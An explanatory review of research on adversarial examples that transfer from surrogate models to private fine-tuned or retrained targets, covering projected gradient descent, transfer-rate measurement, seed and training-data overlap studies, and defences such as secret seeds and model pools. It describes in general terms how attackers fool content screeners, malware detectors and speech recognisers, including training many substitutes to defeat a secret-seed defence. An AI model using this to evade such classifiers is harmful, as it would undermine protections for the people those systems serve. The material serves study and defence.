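# How shared training data and shared pretrained weights help adversarial examples transfer to fine-tuned models

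## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and what two models can share

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda. An image classifier called GoogLeNet labelled the original correctly, but labelled it a gibbon with high confidence after researchers added a pattern of noise too faint for a person to notice. Such attacks on spam filters date back to at least 2004, according to the US standards institute NIST (2025), and in 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks. Researchers have since found the same weakness in speech recognition, malware detection and text processing.

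An attacker needs a model's weights, the numbers set by training, to compute an adversarial example efficiently. Many organisations keep their weights private, but this gives less protection than it might, because an adversarial example made on one model often fools another. Researchers call this transfer. Its frequency varies enormously between pairs of models, and one plausible reason is that some pairs have much more in common than others. Two models may have learned from the same data or started from the same public weights. Organisations now very commonly take a public model, train it a little further for their own purpose and keep the resulting model private.

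### The attack

The surrogate is the model that the attacker holds and uses to make adversarial examples. The target is the model that the attacker wants to fool but cannot inspect. Some papers call these the "source" and the "victim". The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original, and the perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the attack may make. For images, the limit usually applies to each colour value separately, so with ε = 8/255 no value may change by more than 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Other studies limit the overall length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

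A white-box attack uses full access to the target model's weights, and so gives a worst case. "Black-box" is used less consistently. Wiyatno and colleagues use it for an attacker who can see the target's outputs, while Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use it for one who cannot query the target at all. "Zero-query attack" is a clearer name for the stricter case, in which the attacker sends the target nothing before the finished adversarial example. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) study this case in *TransferBreaker*, where the attacker has a public speech recogniser and the target is a private model fine-tuned from it.

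The standard way to make an adversarial example is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed as the strongest attack of its type. It uses the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient is taken with respect to the input, so it gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss and how strongly it would do so.

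1. Start from the original input, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Move every pixel one small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Where the total change now exceeds the budget, cut it back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times and keep the result.

The attack raises the loss; the word "descent" comes from ordinary training, which lowers it. A typical setting, from the benchmark in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), is a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255 each. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs all the steps on the surrogate and only then gives the resulting example to the target.

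An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen by the attacker. "Targeted" refers to that chosen answer, not to the target model. Targeted attacks transfer much less readily. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that targeted examples made on a single image classifier with the methods of the time almost never made another classifier give the chosen label.

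The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples made on the surrogate that also fool the target. Researchers disagree about what to divide by. Wang and colleagues divide by all the adversarial examples. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is stricter and requires both models to be right before the perturbation and wrong after it. The choice can change the rate considerably. Suppose a target misclassifies 20 of 100 clean images, and after an attack it still misclassifies those 20 and also misclassifies 30 of the other 80. The rate is 50% over all images and 37.5% over the images that the target originally classified correctly.

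### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Suppose a photo-sharing site wants software that screens uploads for violent pictures. Training an image model from scratch would take far more labelled pictures than the site has, so it downloads a public model already trained on a large, general set of labelled photographs such as ImageNet. This initial training is called pretraining, and the downloaded model is called the base model.

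The base model has two parts. The backbone, which holds nearly all the weights, turns a picture into features, a list of perhaps a thousand numbers that summarise its content. The head is a small final part that turns the features into an answer, in this case the name of an ImageNet category. The site replaces this head with a new one that has two answers, "allow" and "block", and trains the model further on its own labelled uploads. Full fine-tuning allows this training to change every weight, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes or adds only a small set of weights. LoRA, the best-known parameter-efficient method, leaves the original weights as they are and trains small additional matrices beside them.

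An attacker cannot download the finished screening model but can download the base model, which makes it an obvious surrogate. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) studies this situation for vision transformers, a common type of image network. Because the fine-tuning task is often completely different from the pretraining task, the attack targets the backbone's internal features rather than its outputs. The aim is to move the features far enough (feature displacement) that whatever head the site has attached gives wrong answers. Mamede and colleagues work with real screening models, which detect faked faces. They took networks pretrained on either ImageNet or face recognition and fine-tuned them to tell authentic faces from manipulated ones.

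### Degrees of relatedness

Two models can be unrelated, nearly identical, or somewhere in between. In the table, a random seed is the number that determines a network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

| Surrogate and target | Training data in common | Weights in common |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models | Little or none | None |
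| Same task, different data | The kind of data, but not the examples | None |
| Same data, different seed | All | None |
| Same pretraining data, separate weights | The pretraining data | None |
| Same pretrained weights, fine-tuned separately | The pretraining data, and perhaps some fine-tuning data | The starting point |
| Successive checkpoints of one model | Nearly all | The earlier checkpoint is the later one's starting point |

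Some real pairs of models do not fit neatly in one row. For example, large language models from rival companies count as unrelated, but they were all trained on much of the same internet text.

Studies often mix the effects of shared data and shared weights. This is easy to do because models that start from the same pretrained weights also share the pretraining data, although models can share data without sharing weights. If attacks transfer well from a public base model to models fine-tuned from it, either the shared weights or the shared data could be responsible. Only a comparison with a second base model, pretrained separately on the same data, would distinguish the two causes, and pretraining a second large model is expensive.

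Even if training on the same data leads two networks to the same behaviour, their internal features can differ, and an attack on those features may then fail to transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small proof. One network computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its list of features and w holds the weights of its head. A second network has features Q⁻¹φ(x) and head Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The two matrices cancel, so both networks give the same answer to every input, and an altered input does exactly the same damage to both. But if Q is a random rotation, the change to the features that most harms the first network is as likely to help the second as to harm it. The average size of its effect on the second is roughly √(2/(πH)) of the original harm, where H is the number of features, or about 2.5% for a thousand features.

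Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, but their measurements are consistent with the rotation account. They fine-tuned one Llama 3 language model on three datasets, saved checkpoints along the way and compared the internal representations of the resulting 13 models. They used the cosine of the angle between two representations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Every pair of these models scored above 0.9, while pairs of independently developed language models scored below 0.05. On a second measure that ignores rotations, the independent pairs ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99, so some of them seem to have much the same structure, rotated. Shared weights keep the orientation the same too, which helps an attacker who targets the features.

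### Gradients that point the same way

There is a simple account of when a perturbation transfers, which Demontis and colleagues derived. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at an input x, and s the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same input. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by approximately

δ · g

since over a short distance the loss behaves like a straight line. The attacker does not know g. The best available move is to spend the whole budget along the surrogate's gradient, which gives δ = ε s/‖s‖, where ‖s‖ is the length of s. Putting this into the first expression gives

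rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (s · g)/‖s‖ = ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is at most 1, and it reaches 1 when the surrogate is the target itself, so the white-box attack is the upper limit. This version limits the overall length of the perturbation. With a limit on each pixel, the attacker uses the signs of s instead, and a similar result holds.

Some made-up numbers show the size of the effect. Take ε = 0.1 and a target gradient of length 20.

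| Surrogate | Cosine | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Close relative | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| The target itself | 1 | 2.0 |

On this account, whatever two models share helps the attacker to the extent that it aligns their gradients. The length of g depends only on the target. A target with long gradients is easier to fool from any surrogate, and in *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) adversarial examples with a larger gradient on the target tended to transfer better, regardless of how they were made. A study of alignment should therefore hold gradient length constant. *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization* (2019) did so by training both models in each pair to have gradients of similar size. Nafez and colleagues have since used the same linear approximation to design a defence.

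Measured cosines between separately trained models are low. Liu and colleagues found averages of 0.01 to 0.04 among five ImageNet classifiers. *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports 0.185 among the surrogates used for a standard attack, but 0.024 between surrogates and unseen targets. Yet one-step gradient attacks in Liu and colleagues' experiments fooled the other classifiers on 75% to 93% of images, which raises the question of whether the account is wrong.

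Liu and colleagues' attacks transferred between models whose gradients had a cosine of 0.02. This badly strains the idea that transfer depends on aligned gradients, but probably doesn't refute it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 dimensions, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so 0.02 is well above chance. The perturbations were also large, typically changing each colour value by 23 steps out of 255. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of that size has a length of about 36 over the whole image, and even a small fraction of that length is a large change along the target's gradient. When Liu and colleagues used much fainter perturbations, of one or two steps, no more than 16% of the images fooled another model.

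But the linear approximation of the loss holds for small perturbations, or for larger ones if the loss curves little, as Demontis and colleagues write. Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations match the gradient at the starting point less closely as they grow, and some even pointed against it. Zhang and colleagues include both curvature and alignment in their lower bound on the chance of transfer. In attacks with many steps, the surrogate's gradient also changes at each step. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that the gradients of surrogate and target may drift further apart after the first few steps. A rise in loss doesn't always cause a mistake, and whether a rise of 1.2 changes the answer depends on how confident the target was to begin with.

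### What to compare a transfer rate with

Suppose 60% of the adversarial examples made on a public base model fool a private model fine-tuned from it. We can learn almost nothing about the effect of shared weights from that figure unless we also know how often examples made on an unrelated surrogate, with the same attack and budget, fool the private model. If that rate is 55%, the relationship between the base and private models has added 5 percentage points, whereas if it is 10%, the relationship has added 50.

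An unrelated surrogate is needed as a control because the transfer rate also depends on the attack method and the choice of surrogate, apart from any shared data or weights. Wang and colleagues kept the surrogate (ResNet-50), the target (VGG-16) and the budget fixed and varied only the attack method, and the rate ranged from 36.5% to 87.8%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) obtained high rates under a widely used test just by choosing a different surrogate, and concludes that such a test can overestimate genuine transferability. The unrelated surrogate should therefore match the related one in architecture and accuracy as closely as possible. Otherwise, the comparison will partly measure which model is the better surrogate in general.

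Even random noise fools models if it is strong enough. Noise about as strong as the attacks in Liu and colleagues' study made the five classifiers err on roughly 14% to 33% of images that they had all classified correctly. The perturbation budget also has to be the same for both surrogates when comparing them. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared models of the fly's visual system with ordinary convolutional networks trained on the same motion-detection task. When the budget was the smallest that worked on each surrogate, perturbations transferred less often between the fly models (15%) than between convolutional networks differing only in seed (29%). At one fixed budget, they transferred more often between the fly models (61%) than between the convolutional networks (50%).

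When architecture, pretraining and training data all vary, a single control is not enough to separate their effects. Detectors that share their pretraining may also share an architecture more often, so a simple average over all such pairs would attribute the effects of both to pretraining. Mamede and colleagues avoid this by comparing pairs that differ in one property and match in the others, then averaging the differences.

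## Networks that differ only in their random seed

Two networks with the same architecture, dataset and training method can still end up with entirely different weights if their random seeds differ. Such networks have as much in common as two models can without sharing weights, so the rate at which adversarial examples transfer between them is a useful baseline. If attacks transfer from a base model to its fine-tuned versions no more often than this, the shared pretrained weights probably add little.

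### One hundred copies of the same classifier

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, asked whether an attacker who knows everything about a target except its weights can tell in advance if a given adversarial example will work. They trained 101 copies of the image classifier VGG19 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They used one copy as the surrogate and the other 100 as targets. They made 100 adversarial versions of each of 100 test photographs on the surrogate, then tried all 10,000 on every target.

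An example fooled 36% of the targets on average. In 23% of attempts the target also gave the same wrong label as the surrogate, which is what Katzir and Elovici mean by targeted transfer. For a simpler network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the rates were only 8% and 2%. Yet the same digit examples fooled random forests, a different kind of model built from decision trees, 74% of the time. A model similar to the surrogate can therefore be harder to fool than a very different one if the different model is fragile.

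The transfer rate depended heavily on the choice of photograph. On CIFAR-10, its standard deviation was 0.19 among perturbations of one photograph and 0.45 among all the examples. Even so, different perturbations of the same photograph often fooled different sets of targets.

Katzir and Elovici then trained 102 copies and used two of them as surrogates. They ran the attack with identical settings on both to produce matched pairs of examples, and tried each pair on the other 100 copies. The two examples in a pair had the same outcome in 80% of attempts, or 82% for targeted transfer. Much of this agreement came from pairs in which both examples failed. Without these joint failures, agreement fell to 27%, or 14% for targeted transfer.

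The paper says the lower figures leave out examples that fooled no target, but that can't be quite right, because even two unrelated surrogates with equal success rates would agree at least half the time. The 27% makes more sense as the share of attempts in which both examples worked, out of those in which at least one did. If so, the figures imply that an example fooled a given target about 17% of the time overall, but about 43% of the time when its counterpart from the other surrogate had fooled the same target. The surrogate's seed therefore matters a lot, though the outcomes are far from independent.

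Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer attacks pose little threat when the attacker must be confident of succeeding. Someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition, for example, would not accept a 20% chance of being caught. But their attack moves along the surrogate's decision boundary, the surface where its predicted class changes, and ends very close to it. The surrogate only just misclassifies such an example, so a slightly different boundary in the target is enough for the target to classify it correctly.

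### Stable averages and uncertain examples

Stronger attacks give very different results. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies of each of three architectures and used every copy as a surrogate against the other nine, giving 90 pairs per architecture. They also varied the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam rescales the changes so that weights with small gradients move too.

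The table gives their transfer rates on CIFAR-10 for projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. The transfer rate is the fraction of adversarial examples that fooled the surrogate and also fooled the target, out of all those that fooled the surrogate. It includes only images that both networks originally classified correctly. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across the 90 pairs.

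| Architecture | Both trained with SGD | Both trained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89.9% ± 1.1 | 98.2% ± 0.3 |
| VGG11 | 58.6% ± 1.7 | 51.8% ± 4.3 |
| VGG11 with batch normalisation | 83.0% ± 1.1 | 49.1% ± 2.3 |

Changing the seeds shifted the transfer rate by a few points at most, whereas changing the optimiser shifted it by as much as 34. Adam made attacks transfer more often between ResNets but less often between VGG networks, so Ravikumar and colleagues do not recommend either optimiser to defenders. The small effect of seeds was measured on small image classifiers, but it is also reassuring about the results of studies that do not repeat training with different seeds, such as Mamede and colleagues' comparison of deepfake detectors.

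Ravikumar and colleagues also report that examples made on SGD-trained networks transfer well to Adam-trained ones, but not the other way round. Their clearest evidence comes from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate by a chosen margin. On ResNet18, at a margin of 30, 88% of its examples transferred from SGD to Adam, but only 15% transferred from Adam to SGD. The perturbations made on Adam-trained networks at this margin were about a quarter as long as those made on SGD-trained networks. With projected gradient descent, where the perturbation budget is fixed, the rates were 92% and 95%, respectively. Most of the asymmetry on ResNet18 therefore seems to come from the difference in perturbation size.

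Both studies can be right, because a steady average transfer rate doesn't show which examples succeed. If each of 9,000 examples had an independent 90% chance of fooling any target, every target would have a transfer rate within about one point of 90%, but nobody could predict which examples would fail on the next target. The rate would be just as steady if the same 900 examples failed every time. Katzir and Elovici's results lie between these extremes.

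The gap between 36% and 90% probably comes more from the attack than from the networks. When Ravikumar and colleagues used attacks that stop at the smallest successful perturbation, only 4% to 6% of examples transferred between SGD-trained ResNet18 copies. Raising the margin of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 0 to 30 increased the rate from 4% to 83%, but it also made the perturbations more than five times as long. In Dhawan's fly-vision study, transfer between convolutional networks that differed only in their seed also rose with the perturbation budget.

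Uncertainty about single examples must shrink as the average transfer rate approaches 100%. At the 98.2% that Ravikumar and colleagues measured between Adam-trained ResNets, examples from two surrogates can have different outcomes in at most about 4% of attempts. Katzir and Elovici's claim that prediction is practically impossible therefore holds for perturbations that barely work, but not for attackers who can use larger ones. The attacker in their airport example would still have about a one in fifty chance of being caught, which might deter some people.

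### Why separately trained copies share weaknesses

In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) found that the adversarial directions of two networks trained on the same task begin to align before either network has learned anything useful. He started the networks from different random weights and trained them to tell cats from dogs, giving them different images in the early steps. At each step he measured the angle between the two networks' most harmful perturbations for the same test image.

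Before training, the angle was nearly 90°, as expected for random directions in 3,072 dimensions. After one training step it was below 40° (a cosine of more than 0.77). Both networks' accuracy was still at chance (50%) then, and started to improve only at the third step for one and the tenth for the other. BenShmuel also saw early alignment in convolutional networks and in a VGG11 trained on two ImageNet categories.

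BenShmuel counts an angle of 140° as 40°, so two networks with nearly opposite adversarial directions would appear closely aligned, even though a perturbation that harms the first would help the second. The angles therefore show that the two networks become sensitive along a common line, but not that attacks transfer at that stage.

His explanation, which he tested on fully connected networks, has two parts. The first is that the weights of different first-layer neurons change in similar directions in the first training step, even across the two networks. The average angle between these changes was 74° to 76°, compared with 89° for random directions. Some similarity is expected because SGD changes a first-layer neuron's weights by a weighted sum of the images in the batch, and photographs have a lot in common. The second part is that the adversarial direction is a weighted sum of the first-layer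 neurons' weights, so the two networks' adversarial directions are similar if the changes are large enough to outweigh the random starting weights.

The effect is stronger with Adam. If g is the gradient for one weight and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, the first change to that weight is

SGD: −ηg  Adam: approximately −ηg/|g|

Adam moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient, and so overwrites more of the random initial weights. This is consistent with the high transfer rate between Adam-trained ResNets in *TREND*, but not with the VGG results, where Adam lowered the transfer rate.

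BenShmuel suspects that early alignment has lasting effects. When he trained the same convolutional architecture with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.0001, the final accuracies were similar but the final angles were very different. This is only suggestive, because a hundredfold change in the learning rate also affects much else in training.

A newer explanation concerns what networks have learned by the end of training. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the fact that networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions. The directions for these concepts cannot all be at right angles, so activating one concept partly activates others. If aᵢ is the strength of concept i and vᵢ is its direction, of length 1, the network reads concept j as

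aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j

An attacker can exploit interference by slightly changing many apparently irrelevant concepts, so that their effects add up to a wrong answer.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks that had to represent many classes in a few dimensions, for example seven classes in two. They could calculate the best possible perturbation from the arrangement of the directions representing the classes, and projected gradient descent found nearly the same perturbation, with cosines of 0.92 or more. Attacks transferred between networks at rates from 5% to 98%, and the rate was higher when the networks' arrangements were more alike. Rotating a whole arrangement does not affect an attack on the input, as in Gupta and colleagues' proof.

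Correlations in the training data limit which arrangements a network can settle on. The less freedom the data leave, the more weaknesses copies with different seeds should share. This would help explain why seed-only transfer rates vary so much across settings. However, the 5% and 98% rates come from toy networks. Stevinson and colleagues also found the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, but that is weaker evidence about how often attacks transfer between real classifiers.

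### Retraining with a secret seed

Mądry and colleagues measured how much a secret random seed protects a network when the attacker has a copy trained with a different seed. They had hardened both networks by adversarial training, which replaces the training images with adversarial versions of them. On CIFAR-10, a seven-step white-box attack reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. The same attack, made on the independently trained copy, reduced it to 64.2%, a drop about 60% as large. On MNIST, the drop was about a third as large as the white-box one. A difference in training method protected the network far more than a different seed did. When the attack was made on a copy trained only on ordinary images, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only to 86.0%.

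The rates in *TREND* show that ordinary networks get less protection, at least when the budget is large. The best recent test is in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), which studied Magika, a Google model that identifies file types and helps Gmail send attachments to the right malware scanner. For the same amount of alteration, the attack succeeded in 90% of cases when it used the deployed weights and in 35% when it used a single substitute trained from a different seed. The substitutes' training data were similar but not identical to Magika's, so the seed may not account for the whole drop.

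The protection did not last once the attacker trained more substitutes and looked for alterations that fooled all of them. The attack's success rate then approached that of a white-box attack. Google instead deployed a version that scrambles its input with a secret key before classifying it.

This result changes the conclusion to draw from Katzir and Elovici's experiments, in which each example came from a single surrogate. A secret seed hides which copy the company is using, but an attacker with the training recipe and suitable data can train as many other copies as their computing power allows. An example that fools 99 of 100 such copies will very probably fool the company's copy too. Few of Katzir and Elovici's examples came close to that rate, but their attack wasn't designed to find examples that fool many copies.

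Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi (2018), in *Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness*, proposed training a pool of networks from different random starts and answering each query with a random member. They assumed the attacker has full access to one member. On CIFAR-10, the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack reduced that member's accuracy to zero, but a pool of ten still classified 81.6% of the altered images correctly, compared with 84.6% of the originals. Raising the attack's margin from 0 to 20 lowered the pool's accuracy to 58.9%.

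The 81.6% is an average over ten runs that differed by only about one point, which suggests that the attacker's own network was never selected from the pool. It should be selected a tenth of the time, which would lower the long-run average to about 73%. More importantly, random selection adds no protection here beyond that of a single secret network. Carlini–Wagner examples with no margin hardly transfer between seeds anyway, as Ravikumar and colleagues found. Against a zero-query attack, a pool that includes the attacker's network is worse than one secret network. Random selection could still hinder an attacker who learns about the target by querying it repeatedly.

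The pool also kept about 71% accuracy against projected gradient descent at a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255. But this attack was weak, since even the network that the attacker held classified 38% to 44% of the images correctly. At almost the same budget, attacks in *TREND* transferred between ResNet18 copies in 90% to 98% of cases. A pool of those networks would have classified at most about 10% of the altered images correctly.

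Zhou and colleagues considered an attacker who holds ten networks and attacks them jointly. A different random set of ten, voting together, resisted the attack when the margin was zero but was much less resistant at margins of 10 and above. They argue that the defender can always train another set that the attacker has not seen. The Magika results count against this argument, because each additional substitute network made the attack more likely to work on a network the attacker had never seen.

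Speech recognition is an exception. In a targeted attack on a speech recogniser, the altered recording has to produce a whole phrase chosen by the attacker. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites earlier work in which such attacks failed to transfer between copies of the DeepSpeech2 recogniser that differed only in seed. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reports a test in which more than 17,000 adversarial recordings were produced on one DeepSpeech model and none worked on nine others. *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) concludes that attackers cannot realistically count on targeted audio to transfer. A secret seed may have been a defence against the targeted speech attacks of that period, but these failures are weak evidence about untargeted attacks, which only need to garble the transcript.

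## Surrogates trained on some, all or none of the target's data

The networks in the seed experiments all learned from the same images. A real attacker seldom has the target's training set, because companies share their labelled data much less readily than they describe their architectures. The attacker may have part of the training set, other data of the same kind, or only data for a related task.

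### Training sets with no images in common

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) credits Christian Szegedy and his colleagues with first observing transfer, in 2013. To test whether transfer depends on shared training data, they split the 60,000 training digits of MNIST into two halves and trained two small networks on the first half and one on the second. They then looked for the smallest perturbations that fooled one network, and tested the altered digits on the other two.

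The perturbations changed each pixel by about 6% of the range from black to white. Digits altered to fool one of the first-half networks also fooled the other first-half network 26.2% of the time, but the second-half network only 5.9% of the time. Random noise of about the same strength caused the second-half network to make errors 2.4% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations to about 10% of the range, the two transfer rates rose to 98% and 43%, while noise of that strength caused errors only 2.7% of the time.

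Adversarial examples therefore transferred even without shared training images, but sharing images helped a great deal. Architecture can't explain the gap, because the network trained on the second half of the data had the same layer sizes as the surrogate, while the other network trained on the first half did not. The random seed can't explain it either, because it differed in both cases. However, the experiment used only three networks and one split of one easy dataset.

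Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered the first explanation of transfer between training sets, which is that neural networks behave largely like linear models. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* illustrates the idea with two logistic regressions, the simplest kind of linear classifier, trained on different subsets of MNIST's 3s and 7s. The two models learned similar weights. A logistic regression multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the gradient of its loss with respect to the image always points along its list of weights, w, or directly against it, depending on the correct label. For two such models, the cosine between their gradients is therefore the same for every image:

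cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ × ‖w₂‖)

If the surrogate and the target are trained on large samples from the same source, their weights will be close and attacks will transfer, even if the samples share no images.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested this on more models. They split MNIST into five separate subsets of 10,000 digits and trained one model of each type on every subset. With a budget of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions more than 94% of the time and between neural networks at least 49% of the time. These rates count every altered digit that the second model misclassified, including any it would have misclassified without the alteration. The linear explanation predicts the higher rate for logistic regressions. No two models of the same type shared any data, so the experiment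 doesn't measure how much sharing data would have raised these rates.

### Changing the overlap in steps

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, were the first to study partial overlap systematically. In one of their examples, a hospital uses a model to judge patients' pain from their faces. Someone seeking drugs might want to fool the model but could not query it. They could collect and label pictures of faces, but would not know which pictures the hospital had used, or even which categories of pain its model distinguishes.

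Richards and colleagues therefore varied the number of classes that the surrogate and the target had in common, and the percentage of training images they shared within those classes. Each model learned half of a dataset's classes, or 50 of the 100 in CIFAR-100. The percentage of shared images was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%.

They trained every model on half the available images so that changing the overlap would not change the size of the training sets. If a dataset has 60,000 images, two models with no overlap each train on a different 30,000, while two models with complete overlap train on the same 30,000 and the rest go unused.

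The surrogate and target had the same architecture. Richards and colleagues attacked the surrogate with up to 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent. They repeated each combination of class and image overlap five times, choosing new random classes and images each time. They measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy, in percentage points, on test images from the shared classes. This differs from a transfer rate because a target that starts at 60% accuracy can lose at most 60 points.

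The table gives the correlation of each kind of overlap with success.

| Dataset | Shared images | Shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

When the models shared more images, attacks worked clearly better on the two datasets with 100 classes but somewhat worse on CIFAR-10. Richards and colleagues conclude that the effect of overlap depends on the dataset in ways neither attackers nor defenders can foresee, and they have no explanation for it.

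The weaker correlations may be due to chance. The CIFAR-100 experiment had 25 combinations of overlap, and among 25 unrelated pairs of numbers, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.4 about one time in twenty. If the other experiments were similar in size, the only clear results for shared images are the two large positive ones, and the CIFAR-10 result is borderline. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of an effect. A value of 0.82 means success rose fairly steadily with overlap, but the total rise could have been large or small.

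Success also varied much more between repetitions when the models shared few classes. This matters to an attacker who has only one chance, as Richards and colleagues assume. A likely reason is that an untargeted attack pushes an image towards whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. If the surrogate was trained on two similar breeds of dog, the attack will push an image of one towards the other, which may achieve little against a target trained on only one of them.

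To remedy this, they randomly switched off some of the surrogate's classes at each step of the attack, computed the change to the image, and averaged the changes over 100 such selections, so that the perturbation couldn't depend on any one class. With this masked attack, the number of shared classes no longer mattered much, and success rose smoothly with the proportion of shared images. Richards and colleagues suggest that a defender could run the masked attack with few shared classes and no shared images, and treat the result as a lower bound on an attacker's success.

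However, they report masked attacks only for CIFAR-100, Mini-ImageNet and part of ImageNet. On the first two, the ordinary attack's success had already shown a strong positive correlation with shared images. Masking removed the noise caused by class overlap, but they report no masked result for CIFAR-10, where sharing images seemed to hurt the attacker.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Its perturbation budget was 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1, or about 76 steps out of 255, nearly ten times the common budget of 8/255. Changes that large are easy to see, and random noise of that strength alone might cause many errors, but the study has no noise control. Halving the training sets was a sensible way to keep their size constant, but it produced weaker models than those in other studies. The CIFAR-10 models were ResNet-50s trained for 20 passes through the data, while the CIFAR-100 models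 were Wide ResNet-50s trained for 200, so the difference in sign between the two datasets could come from the training as easily as from the images.

Richards and colleagues also repeated the Mini-ImageNet experiment with adversarially trained models. The adversarially trained target was up to 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack than an ordinary target, and the gap was largest when the models shared few classes. They suggest that adversarial training overfits to the defender's own classes and images. But they also adversarially trained the surrogate, so the gap may instead be due to stronger attacks.

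### Does the distribution matter more than the images?

Even when Richards and colleagues' models had no training images in common, both learned from the same collection, with the same kinds of photographs labelled in the same way. An attacker who gathers their own data will usually match the target's data less closely. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that this can reduce the alignment between the surrogate's gradients and the target's. If the target was trained on data from a distribution D, and another distribution D′ is far enough from D, they expect a surrogate trained on D′ to have a lower average gradient cosine with the target than a surrogate trained on D.

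Adversarial training shifts the distribution that a surrogate learns from. Natural images occupy only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, and adversarial examples often lie outside it. The shift grows with the perturbation budget used in training. Zhang and colleagues found that as this budget increased, the surrogate's gradients aligned less well with those of ordinary targets.

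They then tested the hypothesis with four common ways of altering training data, each at five strengths. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels accordingly, Cutout blanks out part of an image, and label smoothing changes only the label, making it less certain. The table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 surrogates fooled an ordinary ResNet-50, with a budget of 8/255. Attacks on a surrogate trained on unaltered data fooled it 79.9% of the time.

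| Alteration of the surrogate's data | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Mixup | 57.1% | 31.3% |
| Label smoothing | 47.5% | 50.7% |
| CutMix | 46.4% | 19.5% |

Cutout, the only one of the four that does not change the labels, reduced the transfer rate and gradient alignment the least. How the attacker labels the data may therefore matter more than small differences between the images. That would make the attack harder in the hospital example, where the attacker has to guess how the hospital classifies pain.

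These alterations change the surrogate's smoothness as well as its alignment. A surrogate is smoother if its gradient changes less when the input moves slightly, and attacks made on smoother surrogates tend to transfer better. Mixup and CutMix mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, so their low transfer rates probably come from both reduced smoothness and reduced alignment. Label smoothing is better evidence for the hypothesis, because it made the surrogates smoother and they still did worse. With small-budget adversarial training, the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of alignment, and the transfer rate to the same ResNet-50 rose to 87.8%. A surrogate trained on a somewhat different distribution can therefore work better if the difference also makes it smoother.

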